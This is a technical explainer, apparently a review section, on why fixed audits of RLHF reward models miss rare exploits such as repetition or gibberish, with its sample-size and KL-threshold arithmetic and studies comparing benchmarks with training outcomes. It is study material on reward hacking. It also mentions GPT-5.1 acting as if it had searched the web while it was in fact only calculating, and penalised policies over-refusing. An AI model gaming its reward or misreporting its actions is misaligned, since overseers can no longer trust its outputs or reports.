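If an auditor had added the 800 random strings to her audit set, the Llama-based model would have passed, because every string scored below GPT-5's answer. She would have had to search for high-scoring text to find the exploit, and if she found nothing, she could conclude only that her particular search couldn't find it.

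Random gibberish is still worth adding to an audit because some models fail on unfamiliar inputs in general. Pang and colleagues' Sudoku classifier and the judges that accepted a colon both failed on inputs that can be produced without an optimizer. Scoring a few hundred gibberish responses takes very little compute and can expose a model with a large average error on such text, but not one whose error is large only on the highest-scoring text.

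## How large would a sample have to be to contain the exploit?

Training starts from the reference policy, so an auditor would naturally sample that policy's responses. The rarer the exploit is among them, the more responses she needs. An exploit can be so rare that she would need billions of responses to see it once, and training can still make it the policy's usual answer.

### What a clean sample rules out

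Suppose a type of output, such as an answer that repeats one token to the end, has probability p under the reference policy. A random sample of n responses misses it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p that a response contains the exploit is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 still misses it 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching it at least once, the auditor needs about 3/p responses, or 30,000 here. If she doesn't find it in n responses, she can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. A clean sample of 2,000 therefore cannot rule out exploits rarer than about 1 in 670. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses 600 responses per prompt, which on any one prompt can rule out only exploits more common than about 1 in 200.

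Small samples do miss harmful responses in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B took the most likely token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, they found at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests.

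### From one in a billion to nearly every answer

The ideal policy under the standard objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose the exploit scores A points more than every other response, and the others all score the same. The exploit's share of the ideal policy's answers is then

share = p·e^(A/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(A/β))

Take p = 10⁻⁹ and A = 2.5:

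| β | A/β | Exploit's share | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 0.03% | 0.003 |
| 0.15 | 16.7 | 1.7% | 0.3 |
| 0.12 | 20.8 | 53% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 98.6% | 20 |

An audit of 10,000 reference responses would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing this exploit. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 3 billion responses.

The change is abrupt because the exploit takes over roughly when

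A/β > ln(1/p)

For p = 10⁻⁹ the right-hand side is 20.7. The penalty for writing the exploit nearly every time is β times about 20 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 2 points and the gain is almost 2.5, while at β = 0.2 the penalty is about 4 points for the same gain.

If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, the auditor would need a thousand times as many responses, but ln(1/p) would rise by only 6.9. At β = 0.1, an extra 0.69 points of score would offset that increase.

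Accuracy figures don't help her find the threshold either. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing β by that constant. Doubling all the scores leaves every ranking unchanged but moves this example from the top row of the table to the bottom row.

### Reweighting the sample she has

The auditor might try to predict the trained policy from her existing sample by giving each response a weight proportional to exp(r/β). This is importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, it takes roughly

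n ≈ e^KL

draws, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the one sampled. At 6 nats that is about 400 responses, which is easy, but at the 20.4 nats of the example it is about 700 million. The rule fixes the exponent rather than an exact count. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the original theorems also bound what happens on either side of it. With far fewer draws, the estimate of a rare event's probability usually comes out too low.

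A sample that is too small may look adequate. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a case with N equally likely points, where the target distribution puts just over half its probability on one of them. Until that point is drawn, all the sampled points have equal weights, so the sample looks balanced. They proved that a sample can pass a common check, which estimates the variance from the sample itself, long before it is large enough to give a good estimate.

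### Reaching the exploit in small steps

Training works from samples too. A run of 1,000 steps, with 256 responses per step, draws 256,000 responses. If the policy never changed, the run would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of producing a one-in-a-billion output at least once, and training can't reinforce an output that the policy never produces.

But the policy changes during training. Suppose the reference policy repeats its closing sentence once in one answer in 10, twice in one answer in 100, and so on up to nine times in one answer in a billion. Suppose also that each repeat adds 0.28 points to the score, so that nine add about 2.5. Answers with one repeat are frequent from the start and score slightly better, so training makes them common. Answers with two repeats then appear more often, and training reinforces those in turn. No step depends on the policy producing an answer much rarer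 than one in 10.

Each repeat adds β × ln 10 to the KL penalty, or 0.23 points at β = 0.1 and 0.46 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1, every repeat raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty, and most of the ideal policy's answers have seven or more repeats. At β = 0.2, no repeat raises the reward enough to offset the added penalty.

Statisticians use the same decomposition deliberately. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make models ramble or repeat themselves. They kept the prompts with the most severe results, generated variations on them, and raised the bar at each round. The probability of an extreme result is then a product of larger ones:

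P(extreme) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(extreme | last level)

With as few as 200 evaluations, the method could find severe cases and estimate their probability. The estimates varied considerably with the distribution of prompts.

Training can follow the steps only if they raise the reward, and the low scores of unoptimized gibberish suggest that drifting from prose towards gibberish would at first lower it. The first step also has to be common enough to appear in a sample, which it wasn't for Lyu and colleagues' untouched policy. Chance also matters. *SimHack* (2026), which studies reward hacking in training on coding tasks, reports that the same starting policy developed very differently under different training settings, and that repeated runs with identical settings began hacking at different times.

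A gradual climb helps the auditor because its lower steps are common. Among 10,000 reference responses, she would expect about 1,000 with at least one repeated sentence, 100 with at least two and ten with at least three, and she could see the score rising with each repetition. So if training can climb to an exploit from ordinary answers, she needs fewer than 3 billion responses to be warned of it, though she would still need that many to see the finished exploit.

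### Where the arithmetic misleads

The miss formula assumes a random sample, but most audit sets aren't random because people choose their contents. An auditor can cover blank responses by adding one to her set, no matter how rarely the reference policy writes them. But if she removes broken text when she cleans her data, her set won't contain any, however large it is.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, make a similar complaint that safety tests use prompts chosen because they are likely to cause trouble. At OpenAI, they instead took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. In retrospect, they found that this method would have revealed a fairly common problem with GPT-5.1 before its release, which was that it used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched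 the web. They acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million. By the miss formula, the chance of seeing it at least once is under 10%.

Their sample also came from the finished model. An auditor who checks a reward model before training has only the reference policy to sample.

The share formula describes the ideal policy, and real training may stop or stall well before reaching it. If a developer stops at 5 nats, the policy cannot write a one-in-a-billion exploit nearly every time, because that takes about 20 nats, though writing it half the time takes only about 10.

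A type of output can include many strings, and its probability is the sum of theirs. The best string that Kwa and colleagues found had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under their base model, so at β = 0.1 it would need an advantage of 134 points to take over. If 10¹⁰⁰ equally probable variants scored equally well, the required advantage would fall by 23 points. An auditor knows neither p nor A for an exploit nobody has seen, so she can't tell which row of the table applies.

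### Extrapolating from the highest scores

She might still estimate how fast high scores become rare, and extend the trend beyond her sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for harmful behaviour. They held the model fixed and varied the prompt. For each prompt they measured the probability of a named bad output, such as a particular sentence on how to make chlorine gas. This gives a number even for a prompt that has never yet produced the output. They converted the probabilities to a score,

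ψ = −log(−log(probability))

and fitted a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored higher still. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in a much larger set.

They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and it was too low in 34% of cases. A method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72% of cases. They also tested forecasts of the chance of at least one bad output across a whole deployment, over up to three orders of magnitude. Those are good results, but extrapolating from 10,000 responses to 3 billion spans more than five orders of magnitude.

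*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out two requirements for the method. The line must stay nearly straight as far as the forecast reaches, and the sample must include the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores. A sample with no examples of the exploit doesn't meet the second requirement.

Suppose one reference response in ten scores above 0.5, one in 100 above 1, one in 1,000 above 1.5, and so on. Ten thousand responses would fit a straight line well, and the line would predict a top score of about 4.5 among a billion. If one response in a billion is a different kind of text that scores 20, the line still fits ordinary responses but greatly underestimates the maximum. More ordinary responses would only make the auditor more confident in the estimate of 4.5.

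Schwarzer and Niekum built a test of this sort. A language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimized against it. By the miss formula, a sample of 44 prompts contains no such attack 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains none only 6% of the time. Forecasts from the small sample were usually too low. The same happened with real user prompts marked as toxic, which were not artificially constructed. There, the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested.

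They argue that when scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can succeed. So they fine-tuned the model until its worst cases followed the line, which cut the squared error in the password test by a factor of about 60. Nobody seems to have tried this on a reward model, and it requires training data that already include the rare kinds of input.

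The shape of the tail also determines whether a KL penalty can work. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than exponentially as t rises. In that case ln(1/p) grows more slowly than the score, so for any β some output is extreme enough to pass the threshold. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat with the Starling reward model and found a roughly bell-shaped distribution. This is reassuring about ordinary responses, but a sample of that size provides little evidence about types rarer than 1 in 5,000. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the statistics behind such forecasts, calls it extremely difficult in practice to check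 how well they extrapolate.

Other methods search for rare outputs. Angell and colleagues modified a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the modified model, and corrected for the change. They could then estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in small models, where some earlier methods often found no examples and so estimated zero. But Angell and colleagues needed a judge that could recognize the harm, and Parulekar and Liu had to specify the exact token they were looking for.

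An auditor of reward models could use the proxy reward as the measure of severity in a procedure like Eshra and colleagues', so that she wouldn't have to name the exploit. She would repeatedly keep the highest-scoring responses, vary them, and raise the score threshold, then read the top-scoring responses. She would be generating new responses at every round, much as training does, and she could miss any exploit that can be reached only through lower-scoring responses.

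## Can better statistics on the same fixed responses reveal the problem?

Better statistics can reveal some errors that a simple audit misses. But Lamparth and colleagues proved that an auditor who knows every score and the true quality of every audited response can still be unable to tell whether a change to the reward model will make the trained policy better or worse. Collecting more responses of the same kind would not help.

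### Correcting a score

The proof is about corrections, because developers who find a bias usually try to remove it. Suppose an auditor finds that a reward model favours long answers. She runs a regression of the scores on several measured features, such as length, expressed confidence and flattery, and gets a coefficient for each. She then subtracts the length term:

corrected score = r(x, y) − g₁ · length(y)

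Here g₁ is the coefficient for length on the audited responses. If she repeats the regression on the same responses, the coefficient for length is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. The correction therefore passes her audit regardless of how it affects a policy in training.

The correction also depends on which responses she audited. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' worked examples, the score includes a feature plus its square. If the feature is length, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, the score rises with length near the average, and the regression gives a coefficient of 1.0. On an audit set whose answers are typically 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the score mostly falls with length, and the coefficient is −1.4. Subtracting the length term therefore lowers the same reward model's reward for length in the first case and raises it in the second.

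In that example, the reference policy's longer answers tended to be better. The correction from the ordinary audit set lowered the trained policy's average true reward by 0.10, and the correction from the short answers raised it by 0.14.

### Four reference policies, one audit

To classify the results of a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare two ideal policies, one trained on the original score and one on the corrected score. They write ΔJ for the change in average true reward. For each spurious feature j that the correction did not target, they write Δⱼ for the change in its average. A feature is spurious if true reward does not depend on it once the other features are held fixed. The four main outcomes are:

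- successful mitigation: ΔJ > 0, and every Δⱼ = 0
- contaminated success: ΔJ > 0, but some Δⱼ ≠ 0
- bias substitution: ΔJ ≤ 0, and some Δⱼ ≠ 0
- overcorrection: ΔJ < 0, and every Δⱼ = 0

The theorem covers every measurement that depends only on the proxy reward r, the corrected reward r′, the true reward R and the features Φ on the audit distribution μ. This class, called 𝓑 in the paper, includes accuracy on pairs, win rates, accuracy at matched style, correlations, regression coefficients and any combination of these. If an auditor adds harder pairs, more features or a held-out split, her measurements are still in 𝓑.

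Theorem 3.9 says that for any β > 0 there are four reference policies, with μ, r, r′, R, Φ and β the same for all of them, such that

B(r, r′, R, Φ; μ) is identical in all four cases, for every B in 𝓑

while the four corrected policies end in the four different outcomes.

The proof reduces each response to three numbers, which the paper leaves abstract but which are called length, confidence and accuracy here. True reward is accuracy alone. The proxy reward is length + confidence + accuracy, and the correction removes length. In the audit distribution, the three numbers are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each reference policy has the same means and variances, but the policies differ in how length correlates with confidence and accuracy.

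With bell curves and a score that is a plain sum, Shapira and colleagues' covariance formula is exact, so removing length from the score changes a feature's average by

−Cov(feature, length) / β

with the covariance taken over the reference policy's responses. At β = 1, the four cases come out as follows:

| Outcome | Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, accuracy) | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
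|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Length falls by 1 in every case, as the developer intended. The effect on accuracy depends on whether this policy's longer answers tend to be more accurate. If they do, the reward for length was accidentally raising accuracy, and removing it lowers accuracy. The audited responses don't show this because they come from a different source, where length and accuracy are unrelated.

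Confidence falls in the substitution row, but this still counts as a new bias because the definition includes changes in either direction. The proof also works if the covariance is −0.5 instead of 0.5, in which case confidence rises.

The same limit applies to ordinary training against a biased reward model that nobody has corrected. If the score is 2 × length + accuracy, training at β = 1 changes average accuracy by 2 × Cov(length, accuracy) + 1. The same audit is therefore compatible with accuracy rising by 1, if length and accuracy are uncorrelated in the reference policy, or falling by 0.5, if their covariance is −0.75.

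The theorem is an existence result about hand-picked policies. It shows that no audit of this kind can guarantee a good outcome, but it doesn't show how often real reference policies differ enough to matter. Audit scores may still be useful predictors, and they correlate with training results across real reward models.

### What unlimited data leaves out

In the earlier example of repeated tokens, two reward models agreed on all the audited responses and disagreed elsewhere. In this proof, the reward model is the same function everywhere. The audit distribution also covers every possible response, so the auditor could collect as many examples of each kind as she liked. But she doesn't know how often the reference policy writes each kind of response, and she can't learn this from her audit set, however large it is.

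This obstacle is separate from sample size, and it disappears if she audits the reference policy's own responses. Lamparth and colleagues say their proof requires the audit distribution to differ from the reference policy's. If the two are the same and she knows β, she can reweight her sample to estimate what the trained policy will do. In the bell-curve example, a few hundred reference responses would easily distinguish a covariance of 0.5 from one of −0.5.

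That works because the relevant pattern shows up in ordinary responses. If the reference policy hardly ever writes an exploit, she again needs an enormous sample. If her answers come from other models, she could weight each one by how likely the reference policy is to write it, but weighting can't account for a type of response that is missing from the set.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

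Lamparth and colleagues also tested whether a correction can do this sort of damage in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each setting four times, for 600 steps per run. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

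| | Original model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

With the largest penalty, the policy's stated confidence averaged 84%, but it was right 41% of the time. Its confidence also became less predictive of which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice exam would have thought the penalty had worked.

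This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in accuracy, because the policies trained without it did as well as the original model. However, the runs varied a lot, and the 95% interval for accuracy at the largest penalty was 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment also used only one reward model, one policy and one set of training prompts.

The evidence that training replaced length with confidence is weaker. Earlier studies found that reward models favour confident answers, and a length penalty discourages hedging, so the explanation is plausible. But average confidence rose by only 0.04, and Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model scored more confident answers higher in these runs. The penalty may have damaged factual answers in some other way.

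An auditor could not easily have guessed from existing measurements that confidence was the feature to watch. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated audit of the same reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026). It tested 17 candidate features, which did not include confidence, and found ten that the reward model favoured and a strong LLM judge did not, such as triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials.

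In the training runs, the policy's tendency to abandon an answer when a user objected showed no consistent change as the length penalty increased. The penalty might have been expected to encourage flattery, given a study by Lamparth and colleagues of 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post.

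According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of penalty on three other language models and found a different side effect, with policies becoming overcautious and refusing too much late in training. Miao, Zhang and colleagues showed this with examples and did not measure it against unpenalized policies.

### Where a better statistic helps

Some failures come from a poor choice of statistic, and an auditor can find them without new responses. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts the curve from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues applied this correction to five reward models and tested the corrected scores with best-of-64 selection on answers from a small Llama model.

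On 512 general prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools answers to all the prompts, so it partly reflects the fact that some prompts get longer answers and higher scores than others. Best-of-N only ever compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction often left a stronger correlation than before, usually in the opposite direction:

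| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After | Win rate against uncorrected choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| Llama 8B (Malik and colleagues) | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

An auditor with several answers per prompt could compute the within-prompt correlation and see that the bias toward length had become a bias against it. But she couldn't tell from this whether the corrected model would choose better answers, since the smallest Skywork model had both the strongest remaining correlation and the best win rate.

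On grade-school mathematics problems, the remaining correlation was positive for all five models. Malik and colleagues' model chose a correct answer 71.5% of the time before the correction and 67.9% after it.

Fein and colleagues proposed removing the direction in the reward model's last hidden state that separates long from short answers to the same prompt. In the same test on general prompts, this correction brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models, and four of them had win rates between 51.5% and 54.4%. The fifth, Malik and colleagues' model, had a win rate of only 46.2%, even though its correlation was almost zero, at −0.011. So selection could get worse even when the right comparison showed almost no remaining bias.

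These differences are modest, and the win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length despite being designed to adjust for it. Fein and Lamparth worked on both the second correction and the paper that tested it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on their corrected scores raised win rates by roughly 7 to 9.5 points, so their correction can work well. The retest shows that a low pooled correlation is not enough to tell when the correction will work.

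Comparing the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction is also useful, because it can reveal a change of scale that accuracy on pairs can't. Removing a feature can make scores vary more if the feature had been partly cancelling others. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the typical size of the score rises from 1.12 to 1.41, which has about the same effect as lowering β by a fifth.

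### Adding the policy's own responses

Theorem 3.10 shows that an evaluator can distinguish the four outcomes if she has the same quantities as before on the responses of the ideal policies, with and without the correction, and a list of the spurious features. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by averages over those responses, which she now has.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N or a short training run with the corrected reward model, using at least two reference policies from different model families. Developers should then report the change in true quality, along with at least the changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

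Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward bias, and none reported enough to meet this standard. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of those the evidence comes from the best-of-N retest. One of the other three, by Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), tested training data rebalanced by length. The resulting policy wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before training, and it lost 45% of its comparisons and won 25%.

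Twelve more works reported that the trained policy improved, but they did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses. No work in the survey measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

This is a demanding standard, and a correction that doesn't meet it may still have worked. Many of the 12 corrections probably improved their policies. A developer who mainly wants better answers might reasonably accept a contaminated success.

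The list of spurious features is a bigger obstacle to finding unseen exploits, because the test covers only the features on it. If OpenAI had followed these recommendations with the Nerdy reward, it would have tracked length, confidence and sycophancy, none of which measures how often a response mentions goblins. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit and say that a developer who passes the test should claim only that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

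The measure of true quality can catch harm that the list misses. If the policy starts to write gibberish, a competent judge will mark it down even if gibberish isn't on the list. This protection is weaker when each response looks fine by itself, as the goblin answers did, or when the judge misses the same flaws as the reward model. Averages can also hide a change. If training makes half the answers much longer and the other half much shorter, the average length may stay the same.

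The theorem also assumes access to the ideal policy's responses, which best-of-N sampling or a short training run can only approximate. Best-of-64 moves the distribution by about 3.2 nats, while Stiennon and colleagues' garbled summaries came from a policy that had moved 260 nats.

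## How well have held-out test scores forecast the trained policy?

Lamparth and colleagues' theorem shows that a good test score doesn't guarantee a good policy, but test scores could still be good forecasts in practice. Researchers have tested this by training policies against many reward models and comparing the results with the reward models' accuracy on fixed test sets. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N selection fairly well, but those of reinforcement learning much less well. For reinforcement learning, it mostly helps by identifying reward models that are plainly bad.

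### Two early comparisons

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each of the ten served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, the researchers measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and calculated

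(G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start)

where G is the average gold reward of the policy trained on the proxy, of the starting policy, and of a policy trained directly on the gold reward. A value of 1 means that the proxy was as good to train on as the gold reward itself.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), run without a KL penalty. Proxies of similar accuracy often gave different results. With one gold reward, quality hardly fell as best-of-N drew more samples, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

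Wen and colleagues also tried to improve the test by using responses from the policy's own starting model, but this made little difference. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose to 0.65 for PPO. This is consistent with Lamparth and colleagues, whose way around the theorem requires reweighting such responses by their scores, whereas plain accuracy counts every pair equally. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a top-ranked response with a middle-ranked one, presumably because training pushes the policy toward the top of the range.

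Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge policies trained with nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and for each prompt the researchers paired the response each reward model ranked highest with one it ranked lower. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models' answers, and collected 12,190 votes.

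The best policy was rated 1216, against 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. Of the measures the researchers tried, a reward model's accuracy on earlier votes from the same website best predicted the final ratings, with a reported correlation of 77%. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

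With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures inflates the result. The negative figure for RewardBench is no more reliable, because all nine had been chosen partly for their high scores on it. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest category of prompts predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, which may be a more useful finding. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

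### RewardBench 2 and the mismatch problem

Malik and colleagues ran the largest comparison of the four. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model, write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and had each of 113 reward models choose one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The researchers used a weak model because stronger ones got so many answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less.

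They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, adequate | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, poor (flipped preferences) | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
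| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the poor reward models, the worst of which made the policy much worse than it had been, but it didn't help distinguish among the nine adequate ones. The one that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better policy than the one that scored 68.7.

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet PPO against it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. It was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy on Tulu. This mismatch is subtle, since both come from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7 across the other 14, because the mismatched models happened to score high on the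 benchmark.

Nobody has established why the mismatch does so much damage. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. Fein and colleagues found something similar when they measured how typical each response was of ten different language models. A reward model's scores had an average correlation of only about 0.1 with this measure, but for individual language models the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. They suggest that this sensitivity to style explains part of the mismatch effect.

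Four other benchmarks also failed to reveal the mismatch. Across the 17 reward models, scores on these tests and RewardBench 2 had pairwise correlations of 0.89 to 0.98. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using that reward model as it is.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model could rank every response correctly yet use nearly all of its score range to separate fluent answers from gibberish. A policy that already writes fluently would then get almost the same score for every response, so training would change it little.

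Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a version of this. Let V be the variance of the scores that the starting policy's own responses to a prompt receive, averaged over the training prompts. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. The bound holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy, however accurate the proxy is. In best-of-N, by contrast, only the order matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This may be part of the reason that accuracy predicts best-of-N better than PPO.

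To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, against six reward models, using a stronger reward model as the gold reward. One of the six was artificial: it ranked responses exactly as the gold reward did but gave them scores that were closer together. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on responses from other models. The second correlation was negative largely because of the artificial model, and the researchers note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

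For the first two passes or so, training on one of the less accurate proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from a proxy levelled off sooner and could reverse. High reward variance speeds up learning whether or not the policy is learning the right thing.

The variance also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and the best reward model differed between starting policies.

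A reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on whose responses the test uses. One reward model, trained only on other models' responses, correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs written by other models but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. A fixed benchmark would have given something like the higher figure. Reward models with this gap in accuracy were poor for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

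### Ordinary quality and degenerate output

All four studies tested whether the trained policy was better on average, and none tried to predict degenerate output. Their designs would also have hidden much of it. Malik and colleagues reported the best saved version of the policy from their PPO runs, so if a policy improved and later collapsed into repetition, only the good result would have appeared. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the reward models scored only responses from the original Llama, so any strange text the policy began to produce during training would not have been rewarded. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may carry a greater risk of overoptimization.

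Wen and colleagues' PPO runs had no KL penalty, which made them more likely to produce strange text. But the gold reward came from the same Llama model as the proxies. If all ten reward models overrated the same gibberish, a policy that wrote it would have counted as a success.

Averages are also insensitive to rare failures. If one answer in 100 were gibberish, a policy that would otherwise score 60 would lose about 0.6 points. Nobody would notice that drop, which is half the spread between the best and worst results among Malik and colleagues' nine adequate reward models.

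So these correlations are evidence about ordinary quality, but there is hardly any evidence on whether more accurate reward models are less prone to degenerate exploits. Discouragingly, the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 scored optimized gibberish far above GPT-5's answers.

### What fixed audits catch cheaply

Many of the faults that policies pick up are visible in ordinary responses, so a fixed audit can measure them before any training. Fein and colleagues, for example, tested for sycophancy by taking questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then adding a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models they tested favored it between 24% and 63% of the time.

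Malik and colleagues' model preferred the right answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, but followed a wrong suggestion 58% of the time. An auditor who tested only correct suggestions would have thought it nearly perfect. Removing a single direction from the model's hidden state had worked for length bias, but here it could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

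The same audit found that all five reward models favoured answers in certain positions in a list of options, a bias nobody had previously reported in reward models. Differences between positions ranged from 2% to 28%.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models and best-of-N selection but did not train policies with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much of each bias a policy would absorb. Singhal and colleagues' experiments suggest that a policy can absorb a great deal of the length bias, and GPT-4o's update suggests the same risk for flattery. A sycophancy test of the reward model trained on users' ratings might well have flagged that problem, and would have taken little effort.

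Fixed audits take little time and effort, which is a strong argument for them in general. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, whereas Frick and colleagues needed nine training runs and six days of voting to compare nine reward models. Fixed audits are also repeatable, so if a new version of a reward model does worse than the old one on the same responses, the responses can't be the cause. That makes a fixed audit a sensible first filter, and Malik and colleagues' three poor reward models show that it works.

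### Searching fixed data for unlisted features

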